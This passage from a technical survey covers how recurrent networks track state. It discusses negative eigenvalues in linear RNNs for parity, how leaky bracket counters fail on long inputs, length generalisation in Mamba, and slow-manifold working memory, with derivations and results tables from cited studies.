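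A linear update can also compute parity. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a solution that leaves the state h unchanged on input 0 and applies h → 1 − h on input 1, so each 1 switches the state between 0 and 1. This update multiplies the old state by −1 on every input 1, and any departure from that factor compounds. With a factor of −0.99, the distance between the two states shrinks to 37% of its original size after 100 ones and to 0.004% after 1,000. With −1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold after 1,000. With exactly −1, old errors persist without growing, but new ones add up. If each step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.5 after 2,500 steps, which is half the distance between the states.

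Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that better training can't remove this weakness. Their theorem concerns affine updates, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a vector, where both may depend on the input but not on the state. Consider a string that should leave every stored state unchanged, such as 11 for parity. The combined map for that string is also affine, h → Ah + b. If it returns two states c₁ and c₂ to themselves, then subtracting one equation from the other gives

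A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂

The map therefore preserves the size of any error along the line between the two states. A nonlinear update can shrink small errors around each state because its slope can be below 1 there and above 1 between the states.

### Negative eigenvalues in linear recurrent models

Many recent alternatives to transformers use affine updates, because computers can process the positions of a long sequence in parallel when the update is linear in the state. Two well-known examples are Mamba, which multiplies each component of its state by a separate factor, and DeltaNet, whose matrices can also mix components. In their original forms, all the eigenvalues of their update matrices lie between 0 and 1.

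Grazzi and colleagues prove that a model with finite precision can't compute parity at every length if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. On a long run of ones, each part of its state converges or grows without alternating, so in finite precision the state eventually becomes constant while the correct answer keeps switching. They extend the eigenvalue range to [−1, 1] with only a small change to each formula, and train the models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols. The table gives the best score from three runs on strings of 40 to 256 symbols, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

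| Model | Parity, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | Parity, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | Modular arithmetic, 0 to 1 | Modular arithmetic, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.314 | 0.971 |

Negative eigenvalues are not enough to count in every modulus. When a single layer with real eigenvalues reads a run of identical symbols, it can end up alternating between at most two values, so it can't count modulo 3. That requires a complex eigenvalue, either in the layer's own matrix or, with several layers, in a product of matrices. This rules out Mamba's separate real factors at any depth, but not products of DeltaNet's matrices, which is consistent with DeltaNet improving much more than Mamba on modular arithmetic.

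These results show which models can represent parity and that some learn it well enough to handle 256 symbols. Chung and colleagues trained a wider range of models, including several from 2025 and 2026, on strings of at most 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, addition modulo 6 and tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged. The next table gives the longest tested length at which each model was at least 90% accurate, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the model did not learn the training lengths.

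| Model | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| RNN with input-controlled gates | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
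| Plain tanh RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

All but the last model have affine updates. These are the best results from a search over settings and random seeds, so a typical training run might do worse. On parity, several affine models reach the limit of the test, and one does so on the ordering task. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that errors persist but not how quickly new ones appear.

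The length at which an affine model fails depends on its error per step. If the readout drifts by an average of e per step and the closest two states are M apart in the readout, the drift reaches half that distance after about M/(2e) steps. With M = 1 and e = 0.001, that is 500 steps. On the ordering task, Chung and colleagues could predict the longest string an affine model would handle from the step at which the spread within each state reached half the distance between states. When they added noise to the hidden states on this task, the tanh network removed the error and kept its states apart. In the affine models they show, either the error grew or the whole state decayed, which also shrinks the differences that encode the answer.

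Another option is to fix the factor at exactly −1 by design. *The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) does this with matrices that reflect the hidden state in a mirror plane, because a reflection has an eigenvalue of exactly −1 whatever plane the network learns. Models that also added an input-dependent vector to the state fitted parity strings of 32 symbols but fell to 50% accuracy at position 512. Without the added vector, the same architecture stayed at 100%. The paper is a preprint that tests a single architecture, with five random seeds per main setting.

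When Howe removed the added vector from the trained models without retraining them, accuracy at the training length did not change, and all five parity models became correct at position 512. This contradicted his prediction that the first group relied on the vector to fit the training strings. The parity models had learned the right automaton, but the vector was pushing the state off it. Even when a model started from an exact solution with the vector at zero, training made the vector larger and ruined performance on long strings.

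Counting modulo 3 remained unreliable even without the added vector, with a median accuracy of 34% at position 512. The need for a precise rotation can't fully explain this. The rotation has to be exactly a third of a turn, and small errors in its angle add up, as in the earlier example of counting modulo 7. But models that tracked rearrangements of five objects also need precise rotations, and they did learn exact solutions. Howe doesn't explain the difference. He notes that another architecture tracks five objects exactly with an added vector, so the vector isn't harmful in every linear model.

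### Transformers and continuous tasks

Van Rossem and Saxe caution that their account of automata doesn't carry over directly to transformers. In an RNN, merging two states matters because the same update map acts on them at the next step, which can create a transition back to an earlier state. An ordinary transformer has no such map, and they cite earlier work in which transformers failed to compute parity at arbitrary lengths.

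They trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and found no clear merging in its hidden states. The number of distinct attention patterns did rise and then fall, which resembles the two phases in the RNN, but this result depended on the tolerance they chose. With a much larger tolerance, all patterns counted as the same throughout training, and with a much smaller one, all counted as different. They say it is unclear how merging attention patterns would produce an algorithm.

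For continuous data, they say that an automaton may give incomplete information and that another kind of description may be needed. The sentiment networks are an example, because the number of states extracted from their line would depend mainly on the tolerance, as the number of fixed points does. No finite automaton can perform a task that needs unbounded counting. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on balanced parentheses, each new counterexample led to a machine that handled one more level of nesting.

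## Predicting where a learned counter fails on long inputs

Automaton extraction fails on balanced parentheses because the task has no finite set of states. The simplest language of this kind is aⁿbⁿ, which contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Seven b's complete the string after seven a's but not after eight, so the hidden states in the two cases must differ, and the same holds for any two numbers of a's. Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of one type, requires the same kind of memory for depth, the number of brackets still open.

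Finitely many attractors can't supply all these states. If the hidden state settles into one of k attractors after each symbol, at least two of the depths from 0 to k must share an attractor, and the network will respond identically to those depths from then on. A cycle doesn't help, because it counts only modulo its period.

No network on a real computer can count without limit. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple RNNs with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite automata recognise. But a counter stored as a 32-bit floating-point number can still go up in ones to 16,777,216, and each extra bit of precision doubles that range. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) gives a counting construction whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Trained counters usually fail long before they reach the limit set by their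 precision, because their weights are slightly wrong.

### The error of a leaky counter

One linear unit is enough to count. It adds 1 to its state for an opening bracket, subtracts 1 for a closing one, and multiplies the old state by a weight w:

h_t = w·h_{t−1} ± 1

If w is exactly 1, the state equals the depth. If w is slightly below 1, the count leaks away. Starting from zero, the state after n openings is

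1 + w + w² + … + wⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − wⁿ)/(1 − w)

The n closings multiply this by wⁿ and subtract the same sum, which leaves

h_{2n} = −(1 − wⁿ)²/(1 − w)

The right answer is 0, so the error has size (1 − wⁿ)²/(1 − w). This is roughly n²(1 − w) when n(1 − w) is small.

Suppose the network reports a complete string when its state is within 0.5 of zero, and let w be 0.9995. At n = 25, the deepest nesting that fits into 50 brackets, the error is 0.31 and the network answers correctly. The error passes 0.5 at n = 32 and reaches about 98 at n = 500. The network would therefore make no mistakes in a test on strings of up to 50 brackets, but anyone who knew w could calculate the depth at which it fails, which is about 1/√(2(1 − w)).

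To double that depth, the leak has to be four times smaller. A depth of 500 needs w to be within 0.000002 of 1. But any w between about 0.9992 and 1.0008 handles every string of up to 50 brackets, so the training examples don't force w to be close enough to 1.

Whether w is below or above 1 determines where the first mistake appears. With w = 0.9995 and 500 openings followed by 500 closings, the state drops below 0.5 at the 400th closing, when 100 brackets are still open. With w above 1, the state is too high, so the first mistake comes at the end of the string, where the network classifies the complete string as incomplete.

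The error depends on nesting depth as well as length. For a balanced string, it is roughly (1 − w) times the sum of the depths after each symbol. That sum is n² for n nested pairs but only n for n pairs in a row, as in ()(). With w = 0.9995, 500 pairs produce an error of 98 when nested and 0.20 when in a row. In random balanced strings, the sum grows like the length to the power 1.5, so keeping the same error on a string ten times as long requires a leak about 32 times smaller.

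A counter can also fail because its upward and downward steps differ in size. If w is 1 but each closing bracket subtracts 1.001, the error grows by 0.001 per pair and reaches 0.5 after 500 pairs, whether or not the pairs are nested. Comparing nested and flat strings of the same length can therefore distinguish a leak from a mismatch in step size.

Rounding the state to the nearest whole number after every step would remove most of this error. With w = 0.9995, one step loses 0.0005 times the depth, so a rounded counter stays correct at any length as long as the depth is below 1,000. Rounding in effect makes each whole number an attractor. Above that depth, rounding can give the wrong number. Chung and colleagues point out the same danger in methods that periodically reset a drifting state to a valid one, because the new state can stand for the wrong symbol.

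### What exact counting requires

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, prove that these two faults are the only ones a linear unit can have. When an opening bracket adds a and a closing bracket adds b, the unit counts exactly if and only if a/b = −1 and w = 1.

Three short inputs show that the conditions are necessary. The string () must end at zero, so wa + b = 0 and b = −wa. The string (()) must also end at zero, and substituting for b gives wa(w² − 1) = 0. The unit cannot count if w or a is zero, so w is 1 or −1. If w were −1, the input (( would end at zero with two brackets still open, so w must be 1 and b must be −a.

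El-Naggar and colleagues then trained such units on strings of 2, 4 or 8 symbols, with ten runs per setting. In one task the network had to classify strings by whether they contained more opening than closing brackets, and in the other by whether they contained more, fewer or equally many. The paper reports that the models did not meet the conditions, but came closer as the training strings got longer. It plots the distributions of a/b and w but doesn't give the number of runs that failed to meet the conditions.

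The accuracies fit this. On the second task, all ten networks that had no bias (a learned constant added at each step) and trained on strings of 8 symbols classified the training strings perfectly. Their average accuracy fell to 94.4% on strings of 20 symbols and 85.7% on strings of 50. At 50 symbols, the best run scored 100% and the worst 66.7%, which is what a network would score if it got only two of three equally common classes right. A network can score perfectly at 50 symbols without having the exact weights, so the best run may only fail at a longer length than the others.

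### Where trained networks fail

The same researchers had already tested nonlinear networks in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022). They trained single-unit LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks on 10,000 balanced bracket strings of 2 to 50 symbols. At every position, the network had to indicate which brackets could come next, which amounts to determining whether the string so far is balanced. They kept ten models of each type, but chose the ReLU models as the best ten of thirty because many did not learn the task.

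The first two columns of results below come from these models. For the last column, the researchers ran 60 models of each type, saved at various stages of training, on 2,000-symbol strings that repeat 500 openings followed by 500 closings.

| Network | Correct strings, 52 to 100 symbols | Average position of first mistake, 1,000 symbols | Usual first mistake, 500 openings then 500 closings |
|---|---|---|---|
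| LSTM | 100% | 917 | Shortly before position 1,000 |
| ReLU | 74% | 872 | At position 1,000, sometimes earlier |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 | Soon after position 500 |

No LSTM or GRU got a single 1,000-symbol string completely right. One ReLU network managed 4% of them.

The LSTM's early mistakes look like those of a leaky counter. An LSTM keeps its count in a cell state, which it multiplies at each step by a forget gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1. If we treat the gate as constant, it corresponds to w. With a gate of 0.99996, the counter would make its first mistake at position 990 of the nested string but still answer correctly at every depth possible in 100 symbols. The LSTMs also did better when the 2,000 symbols formed many shallow groups, as we would expect of a leaky counter.

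A small leak is hard to remove because the gate is a sigmoid function, which approaches 1 but reaches it only through rounding. A gate value of 0.9995 requires an input of 7.6, and the 0.999998 needed for a depth of 500 requires 13.1. The sigmoid's slope is 250 times smaller at the second input, which weakens the gradient that could push the gate closer to 1. El-Naggar and colleagues rarely found saturated gates in their LSTMs, and training some models for 100 epochs instead of 30 did not help.

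A ReLU network has no gate to saturate and can reach good weights by luck, which may be why the only network that partly succeeded on 1,000 symbols was a ReLU network. Most of its failures came exactly at position 1,000, so its count was too high at the end. We can infer the sign of the error from this position but not its size, since any error above the threshold produces a mistake there. The GRU is limited in a more basic way, because its state is always a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1. The state therefore stays in that range, and a closing bracket can't consistently undo an opening one. Subtractions were relatively large when the count was high, which explains the mistakes soon after position 500.

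These patterns support the proposed mechanisms, but the researchers didn't use any individual model's weights to calculate where it would fail. Instead, they tested how well a model's loss on validation strings, a measure of the size of its errors, predicted the position of its first mistake. Loss explained 51% of the variation for LSTMs, 22% for GRUs and 9% for ReLU networks. Measuring the leak and the step sizes directly might give better predictions, at least for LSTMs and ReLU networks.

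The results seem to contradict Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), who concluded in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting and generalise far beyond their training data. They also trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Their LSTMs with three units were perfect on longer strings in nine runs out of ten and 99.98% accurate in the other, and they found that one unit is enough too. But their longest test strings had 100 symbols, and the LSTMs in the 2022 study were also practically perfect at that length.

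Differences in test length therefore explain why the measurements disagree, but the conclusions still conflict. A test at twice the training length can't support a claim about unbounded counting, because a counter with a leak of 0.0001 passes it with an error of at most 0.25 and then fails at a depth of 71. The plots by Suzgun and colleagues show the cell state rising and falling with the depth, so their LSTMs had probably learned to count, though not exactly.

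Later work has tested newer architectures but has not settled how long an input their counters can handle. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that one-layer LSTMs generalised perfectly at the lengths tested, while modern recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV did much worse. *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark for comparing architectures, finds that most architectures learn to recognise balanced brackets and aⁿbⁿcⁿ if their design allows it.

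*On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) trains models on inputs of 128 symbols and tests them on up to 2,048. At the longest length, a version of xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, scored 0.892 on aⁿbⁿ and 0.763 on identifying the majority symbol. Gated DeltaNet fell to 0.268 on the majority task. The paper describes the xLSTM results as length generalisation, which is fair for a practical comparison, but an exact counter would score higher than 0.892 on aⁿbⁿ.

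### When the output layer hides the counter

A network that barely counts can also reach high accuracy. Only about one in 400 billion uniformly random 30-letter strings of a, b and c has all its a's first, then its b's, then its c's. If the strings outside the language are random, a finite automaton that checks letter order can therefore reject nearly all of them without counting.

In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, using three kinds of negative examples: random strings, strings a limited number of edits away from a correct one, and near misses such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ. In other LSTMs, they trained only the output classifier and left the recurrent weights at their random initial values. The table gives the mean accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ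 over ten runs.

| Negative examples | Whole LSTM trained | Only the classifier trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Edited correct strings | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses | 74.4% | 74.5% |

With near misses as negatives, training the recurrent part did not improve accuracy on average, although the best fully trained LSTM reached 87.5% and the best LSTM with only its classifier trained reached 75.6%. This is strong evidence that accuracy on random negatives is a poor measure of counting.

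Dave and colleagues go further and claim that LSTM counters collapse while the classifier masks the collapse. In their plots of an LSTM reading brackets, the cell state changes steadily during a run of opening brackets, but the count collapses when a closing bracket arrives. Their explanation is partly that the classifier receives the cell state only through a tanh function, which is nearly flat for large counts. For example, tanh(5) and tanh(6) differ by only 0.00008. This doesn't fully explain the errors, because a correct string should return the count to zero, where tanh is most sensitive. Their formula for the final cell state after n a's and n b's, n(ξ⁺ + ξ⁻), suggests that the mismatch discussed above is a simpler cause, because the formula gives zero only if the upward step ξ⁺ and the downward step ξ⁻ have the same size.

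The study also provides less evidence about length than about near misses. Accuracy stays level between 41 and 500 symbols, according to an appendix, whereas a leaking counter should become less accurate as strings get longer. But a network could also stay equally accurate by using a cue that works equally well at all these lengths, such as the order of the letters. Testing a counter therefore requires strings that are both long and nearly correct.

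### Counters with a proof

Some learned networks do count exactly. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for networks that minimise the bits needed to describe the network plus the bits needed to encode the training data using it. The search covered the units and connections as well as the weights. Gradient descent can't change a network's structure, so they used a genetic algorithm. Over 25,000 generations, it mutated networks in a population of 125,000 and kept the better ones.

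This objective favours exact counting because simple numbers have short descriptions. The method writes each weight as a fraction, and in its code a weight of 1 takes 5 bits, while 0.9995, or 1999/2000, takes 47. A leaky counter would have to fit the data much better to offset the extra 42 bits. Ordinary training does not penalise a weight of 0.9995 more than a weight of 1.

The network that the search found for aⁿbⁿ has one counting unit, whose recurrent weight is 1. An input of a adds 2 and a constant subtracts 1 at every step, so the count rises by 1 with each a, from 0 to n, and falls by 1 with each b, back to 0. Lan and colleagues traced every unit through the a's and b's and proved that the output probabilities are correct to within one in a million for every n. They proved similar results for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, for strings with twice as many b's as a's, and for strings with as many c's as a's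 and b's together. Their network for Dyck-1 provably rules out a closing bracket when no bracket is open, and the end of the string while one still is. Its probabilities aren't exact, because the probability it gives to another opening bracket falls with depth, while the true probability stays constant.

None of these proofs needed a search for fixed points, because the networks are small enough to follow by hand. The method did not reach perfect accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ. It also failed to find a network for brackets of two types, which need a stack, although the researchers had built such a network by hand.

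For comparison, they trained 84 configurations of standard RNNs on the same tasks. None reached 100% on the counting languages, and the best for aⁿbⁿ scored 99.8% on strings with up to about 1,000 a's. The score is the percentage of individual predictions that are correct. A network that always predicts another b and never predicts the end of the string would also score 99.8% on these test strings, because it makes only one mistake per string.

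### States that only long inputs reach

A linear counter's Jacobian is w at every state, so measurements at a depth of 5 also hold at 500, which makes the failure depth easy to compute. A search for slow points can still mislead. With no input and w = 0.9995, the state loses 0.0125 per step at a depth of 25, which gives q ≈ 0.00008. This passes the loosest tolerance that Sussillo and Barak used, so the states from short strings would look like a line attractor. At a depth of 500, the state loses 0.25 per step and q is 0.03.

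In a nonlinear network, the states reached on short inputs may give no sign that the network will fail on long ones. Suppose a counter adds 1 for each opening bracket until it reaches 30, and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket. Up to a depth of 25 it makes no errors, and its Jacobian is exactly 1. After 40 openings its state is only 30, so it returns to 0 and marks the string as complete ten closings too early. Holding the input at an opening bracket creates a fixed point at 30, but q, half the squared change in state per step, is ½ at every state up to 29. The gradient of q is therefore zero at the states reached on short strings, and an optimiser started there never finds the fixed point. Running the network on a long row of opening brackets would reveal it.

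Language models have a version of this problem. Mamba and similar models can in principle process text of any length, but their predictions often get much worse beyond the training length. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the *unexplored states hypothesis*, which holds that models fail on long text because it leads to hidden states unlike any that occurred in training. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the values in the state almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

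The best evidence comes from changing the state in which training sequences start, which is normally zero. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained three Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with other starting states. Independent random noise helped the smallest model slightly and the others not at all. Noise with the mean and variance of real final states fixed the two smaller models but not the largest, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Starting from the final state of an unrelated text, which they call state passing, fixed all three for texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With 500 steps, the improvement extended to 128,000 tokens.

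So the starting states had to resemble those that long texts produce, and variety alone was not enough. The training sequences stayed at their usual length. The models trained with state passing had larger states at almost every position and still worked, so large states are not the cause of the failure either.

The hypothesis doesn't predict which algorithm will break down or at what length, so the calculation for a counter is still needed. The improvement in text prediction also doesn't imply exact memory. When Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a small Mamba-2 to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 300, state passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%. It would probably help even less with balanced brackets, because a complete string ends with the counter near zero. One would have to pass on states from the middle of strings to expose the network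 to greater depths.

A later study, *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026), finds that training length is the main influence on how well Mamba handles longer inputs and that state size has no observable effect. This agrees with the hypothesis and counts against the alternative explanation that models fail because their state is too large for the training length.

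*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) shows that a model's performance on long inputs can depend on the task. After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, Mamba's accuracy at retrieving a fact hidden in the text was nearly perfect up to that length, but fell to 76% at 2,000 tokens and 22% at 16,000. Its average score on realistic long-text tasks hardly changed between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

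## Predicting how long a memory survives a longer delay

While a network holds a memory and receives no new input, the same map updates its hidden state at every step. We can predict how long the memory will last directly from the eigenvalues of that map.

### From a time constant to a forecast

Suppose a network stores a value as a deviation from a fixed point, along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.98. After n steps, a fraction 0.98ⁿ of the deviation remains, which is 36% after 50 steps but only 0.004% after 500. If the output layer needs at least a tenth of the original deviation, the memory lasts about 114 steps, or 2.3 time constants.

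An output layer that uses only the sign of the deviation could in principle recover the stored value when only 0.004% of the deviation remains, but noise prevents this. If every step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the accumulated error levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.05, because old errors also fade. A stored value of 1 or −1 shrinks to 0.36 or −0.36 after 50 steps, which is still seven standard deviations from zero. After 150 steps its magnitude is about 0.05 and the sign is wrong about one time in six, and after 500 steps the sign is wrong about half the time.

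### A coarse memory can outlast the decay

This forecast applies to the deviation from one fixed point. A network with several stable points also stores which of them its state is near, and that part of the memory does not decay. Suppose a network remembers a compass direction as a position θ on a ring of states, and the position drifts at each step according to

θ → θ − 0.143° × sin(8θ)

The ring has eight stable points, 45° apart, with an unstable point midway between each pair. The slope of the map at each stable point is 0.98, as in the previous example. A stored direction of 10° drifts to about 4° after 50 steps and to almost 0° after 500, so the deviation from the stable point shrinks at roughly the rate given by the eigenvalue. But the state is still distinct from one that started near 45° or 90°. The error never exceeds 22.5°, however long the delay, and averages about 11° for random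 directions.

Eight basins of equal size preserve three bits of information about the direction. If one basin covered half the ring and the other seven shared the rest equally, they would preserve only 2.4 bits. The amount of information a network retains therefore depends on the sizes of the basins as well as the number of stable points.

The state can also drift steadily around the ring in one direction without stopping, which makes the ring a limit cycle. At 0.143° per step, a stored direction is about 7° off after 50 steps and 180° off after about 1,260. The eight-point ring and the drifting ring might both pass a short test, but only the eight-point ring would still hold a rough direction after a long delay.

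### Why almost any change destroys an exact memory

A network can store a continuous value exactly only if it has a fixed point for every possible value. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) calls this set of fixed points a *continuous attractor* if it also attracts nearby states. A line attractor made of exact fixed points is one example.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

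dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and neither unit below zero is a fixed point, so the difference x₁ − x₂ can store a value. If the inhibition becomes 1% stronger, so that 1.01x₂ and 1.01x₁ replace x₂ and x₁ inside the brackets, the difference grows by about 1% per unit of time until the state reaches one end of the line. If it becomes 1% weaker, the difference shrinks at the same rate until the units are equal.

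Ságodi and colleagues also worked out what happens when all four recurrent weights change at random by small amounts. The line collapses to one stable point with probability ¾, or to two stable points with a saddle between them with probability ¼. The line has zero probability of surviving because a change in the weights generally adds some drift along it, and the memory stays exact only if this drift is zero at each of infinitely many positions.

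Rings are just as fragile. In a published model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, changing the model broke a six-neuron ring of fixed points into 2 to 12 separate points, half of them stable. Making a given change larger, over a range of sizes, did not alter the number of points. Another standard model has a continuous ring only in the limit of infinitely many neurons, and with N neurons it has N stable points. Training adjusts weights in finite, noisy steps, so it will practically never produce an exact continuous attractor.

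### The slow manifold that remains

The fragility matters less than it seems because something close to the original line or ring survives a small change. Ságodi and colleagues apply a theorem by the mathematician Neil Fenichel to bounded sets of fixed points that attract nearby states much faster than states move along them. If the dynamics are smooth and the change is small enough, a set of the same shape remains near the original. It still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay there, except possibly at an edge. They may drift along the set, but only slowly, so it is called a *slow manifold* (a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent). According to Ságodi and colleagues, this explains why Sussillo and Barak could add noise to the weights of their averaging network and still find its memory surface in roughly the same place.

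The slow manifold also gives a simple bound on the error. If v is the highest speed anywhere on it, then after time t

average distance from the stored state ≤ t × v

because no state can travel further than its top speed allows. In the eight-point ring, v is 0.143° per step, so the error after 50 steps is at most 7.2°. After 500 steps the bound allows 71°, more than three times the 22.5° that the stable points permit. The top speed is therefore informative for short delays, while the arrangement of fixed points determines what happens after long ones.

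Ságodi and colleagues give an upper limit of 2π/N on the error at any delay for a ring with N fixed points, counting both stable and unstable ones. The eight-point ring has 16 fixed points, which gives 22.5° again. This limit assumes that the points are evenly spaced. If the points all lie close together on one side of the ring, a direction stored on the opposite side can end up 180° off, however many points there are.

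Conversely, under similar conditions, a change to the dynamics no larger than v can turn a slow manifold into an exact continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues therefore use v to measure how close a network is to that ideal. However, it may be that no setting of the network's weights can produce this change, so a low v does not imply that further training could make the memory exact.

### Errors beyond the training duration

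Ságodi and colleagues tested these ideas on networks trained to remember an angle. In one task, the network had to add up a changing rotation speed for 256 steps and report the resulting direction. In the other, it had to remember a target on a circle for a delay of 50 to 400 steps. They trained simple RNNs with three activation functions, as well as LSTMs and GRUs, with ten networks at each of three sizes. Training with noise in the hidden state favored solutions that correct deviations from the ring.

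The researchers located the slow manifold by running each trained network without noise for 16 times the length of a trial, keeping the slow parts of the trajectories, and fitting a closed curve to them. The solutions they describe all contain a slow manifold that matches the shape of the stored variable. It is usually a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, but less often the states circle slowly on limit cycles that together form a doughnut-shaped surface.

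In the rotation task, the average error at 256 steps stayed within the speed bound. For an infinite delay, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different errors after a long delay.

The researchers predicted the infinite-delay errors by checking which way the state drifts at 1,024 positions on the ring and working out which stable point each position leads to. Long simulations converged to these stable points, which supports the method. They also plotted the error over time for two networks. But the long simulations used to find the slow manifold had no noise, and noise can change which kind of ring is better.

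Suppose random noise moves a stored direction by about 0.5° per step. On an exact continuous attractor, nothing corrects these errors, so they accumulate to a standard deviation of 35° after 5,000 steps. On the eight-point ring, the pull towards the nearest stable point limits the effect of noise to about 2.5°. The exact attractor is more accurate at first, but after about 800 steps its average error exceeds the eight-point ring's 11°. Over a long, noisy delay, a few well-separated stable points can therefore preserve a direction more accurately than an exact continuous attractor.

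The architecture also affects the drift. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) studies networks that divide each unit's activity by the combined activity of a group of units. Trained to remember a target's position, these networks learned nearly continuous attractors across random seeds and network sizes, with top speeds of roughly 0.001 to 0.0001. By the bound, their average error after 1,000 units of time would be at most about 1 at the higher speed and 0.1 at the lower, in the same units as the speed. These limits are inferred from the speeds and do not include noise.

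### Stable points and slow manifolds under test

A more direct test is to lengthen the delay and see whether the network still performs the task. Ghazizadeh and Ching did this in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (published in 2021 under a slightly different title). Their networks receive two noisy stimuli in sequence and have to remember the first through a delay, combine it with the second, and respond at the end of the trial.

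They first sorted 1,524 trained networks by stopping each trial at the end of the delay and letting the network run on without input.

| What the state does after the delay | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at a stable point that stores the memory | 703 | 46% |
| Always moves to a different stable point, which does not store the memory | 534 | 35% |
| Approaches a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
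| Approaches a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

The second group stores the stimulus on slow manifolds that lead towards the stable point. Many eigenvalues at that point correspond to slow decay, so these networks are a trained version of the fading memory described at the start of this section. The share of networks in each group partly reflects the researchers' choice of training settings. Large initial feedback weights favoured stable memory points, while small ones produced only slow manifolds and limit cycles.

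Ghazizadeh and Ching extended the delay, to five times the usual length in their main example. As the theory predicts, the first group's activity stayed at the memory points, and these networks could still use the second stimulus correctly. Networks with slow manifolds kept the memory for up to twice the usual delay, then gradually lost it. These results confirm that the mechanisms differ on delays the networks had not been trained for. A stricter test would calculate from each network's eigenvalues when it should fail.

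When the researchers added noise to the first stimulus, the networks with slow manifolds still worked even when the variance of the noise was more than ten times that of the stimulus. Modest noise made the networks with stable memory points fail, because it pushed their state into the wrong basin of attraction and the attractor then preserved the wrong memory.

Whether stable points protect a memory from noise depends on when the noise arrives. They correct small errors that arise during the delay, as in the ring example, but they also preserve large errors that arise during the stimulus. Ghazizadeh and Ching's result shows that slow manifolds can be more robust to a noisy stimulus, but it doesn't establish which mechanism is more robust to noise during the delay.

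### Which mechanism training finds

In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained about 80,000 networks to find out when memory tasks lead to slow points and when to limit cycles. In their main task, the network briefly receives one of two cues, waits for a fixed delay, and then activates the output that matches the cue. No signal marks the end of the delay, so the network has to keep track of time as well as remember the cue.

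A network can hold a memory through the delay by passing slowly through a region of slow points, or by following a limit cycle whose period is long compared with the trial. Nothing in the task is periodic, unlike the one in which Pals and colleagues found phase-locked cycles. During a trial, both mechanisms can make units become active one after another. After the trial, in small example networks, the slow-point solution came to rest, while the limit cycle repeated the whole sequence.

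To explain whether training finds a slow point or a limit cycle, the paper analyses two models, each with a single trainable number r. The slow-point model follows dx/dt = x² + r from x = 0. When r is small and positive, x grows slowly at first and then diverges to infinity at time π/(2√r), which switches the output on. The limit-cycle model follows x = sin(2πrt) and switches its output on when x becomes negative, at time 1/(2r). Each model can produce a delay of T with the right value of r.

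If r is far too small, the output stays off for the whole trial. A small change in r then doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and training stops. Near the correct value of r, the loss is V-shaped, so the gradient stays large up to the minimum and r keeps jumping across it. If the learning rate is too high, one jump can land in the flat region where the gradient is zero. The critical learning rate is therefore the distance from the correct r to the flat region, divided by the slope of the V.

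The table follows the derivation by Kurtkaya and colleagues. Time is in units of the network's time constant, and R is the length of the response period.

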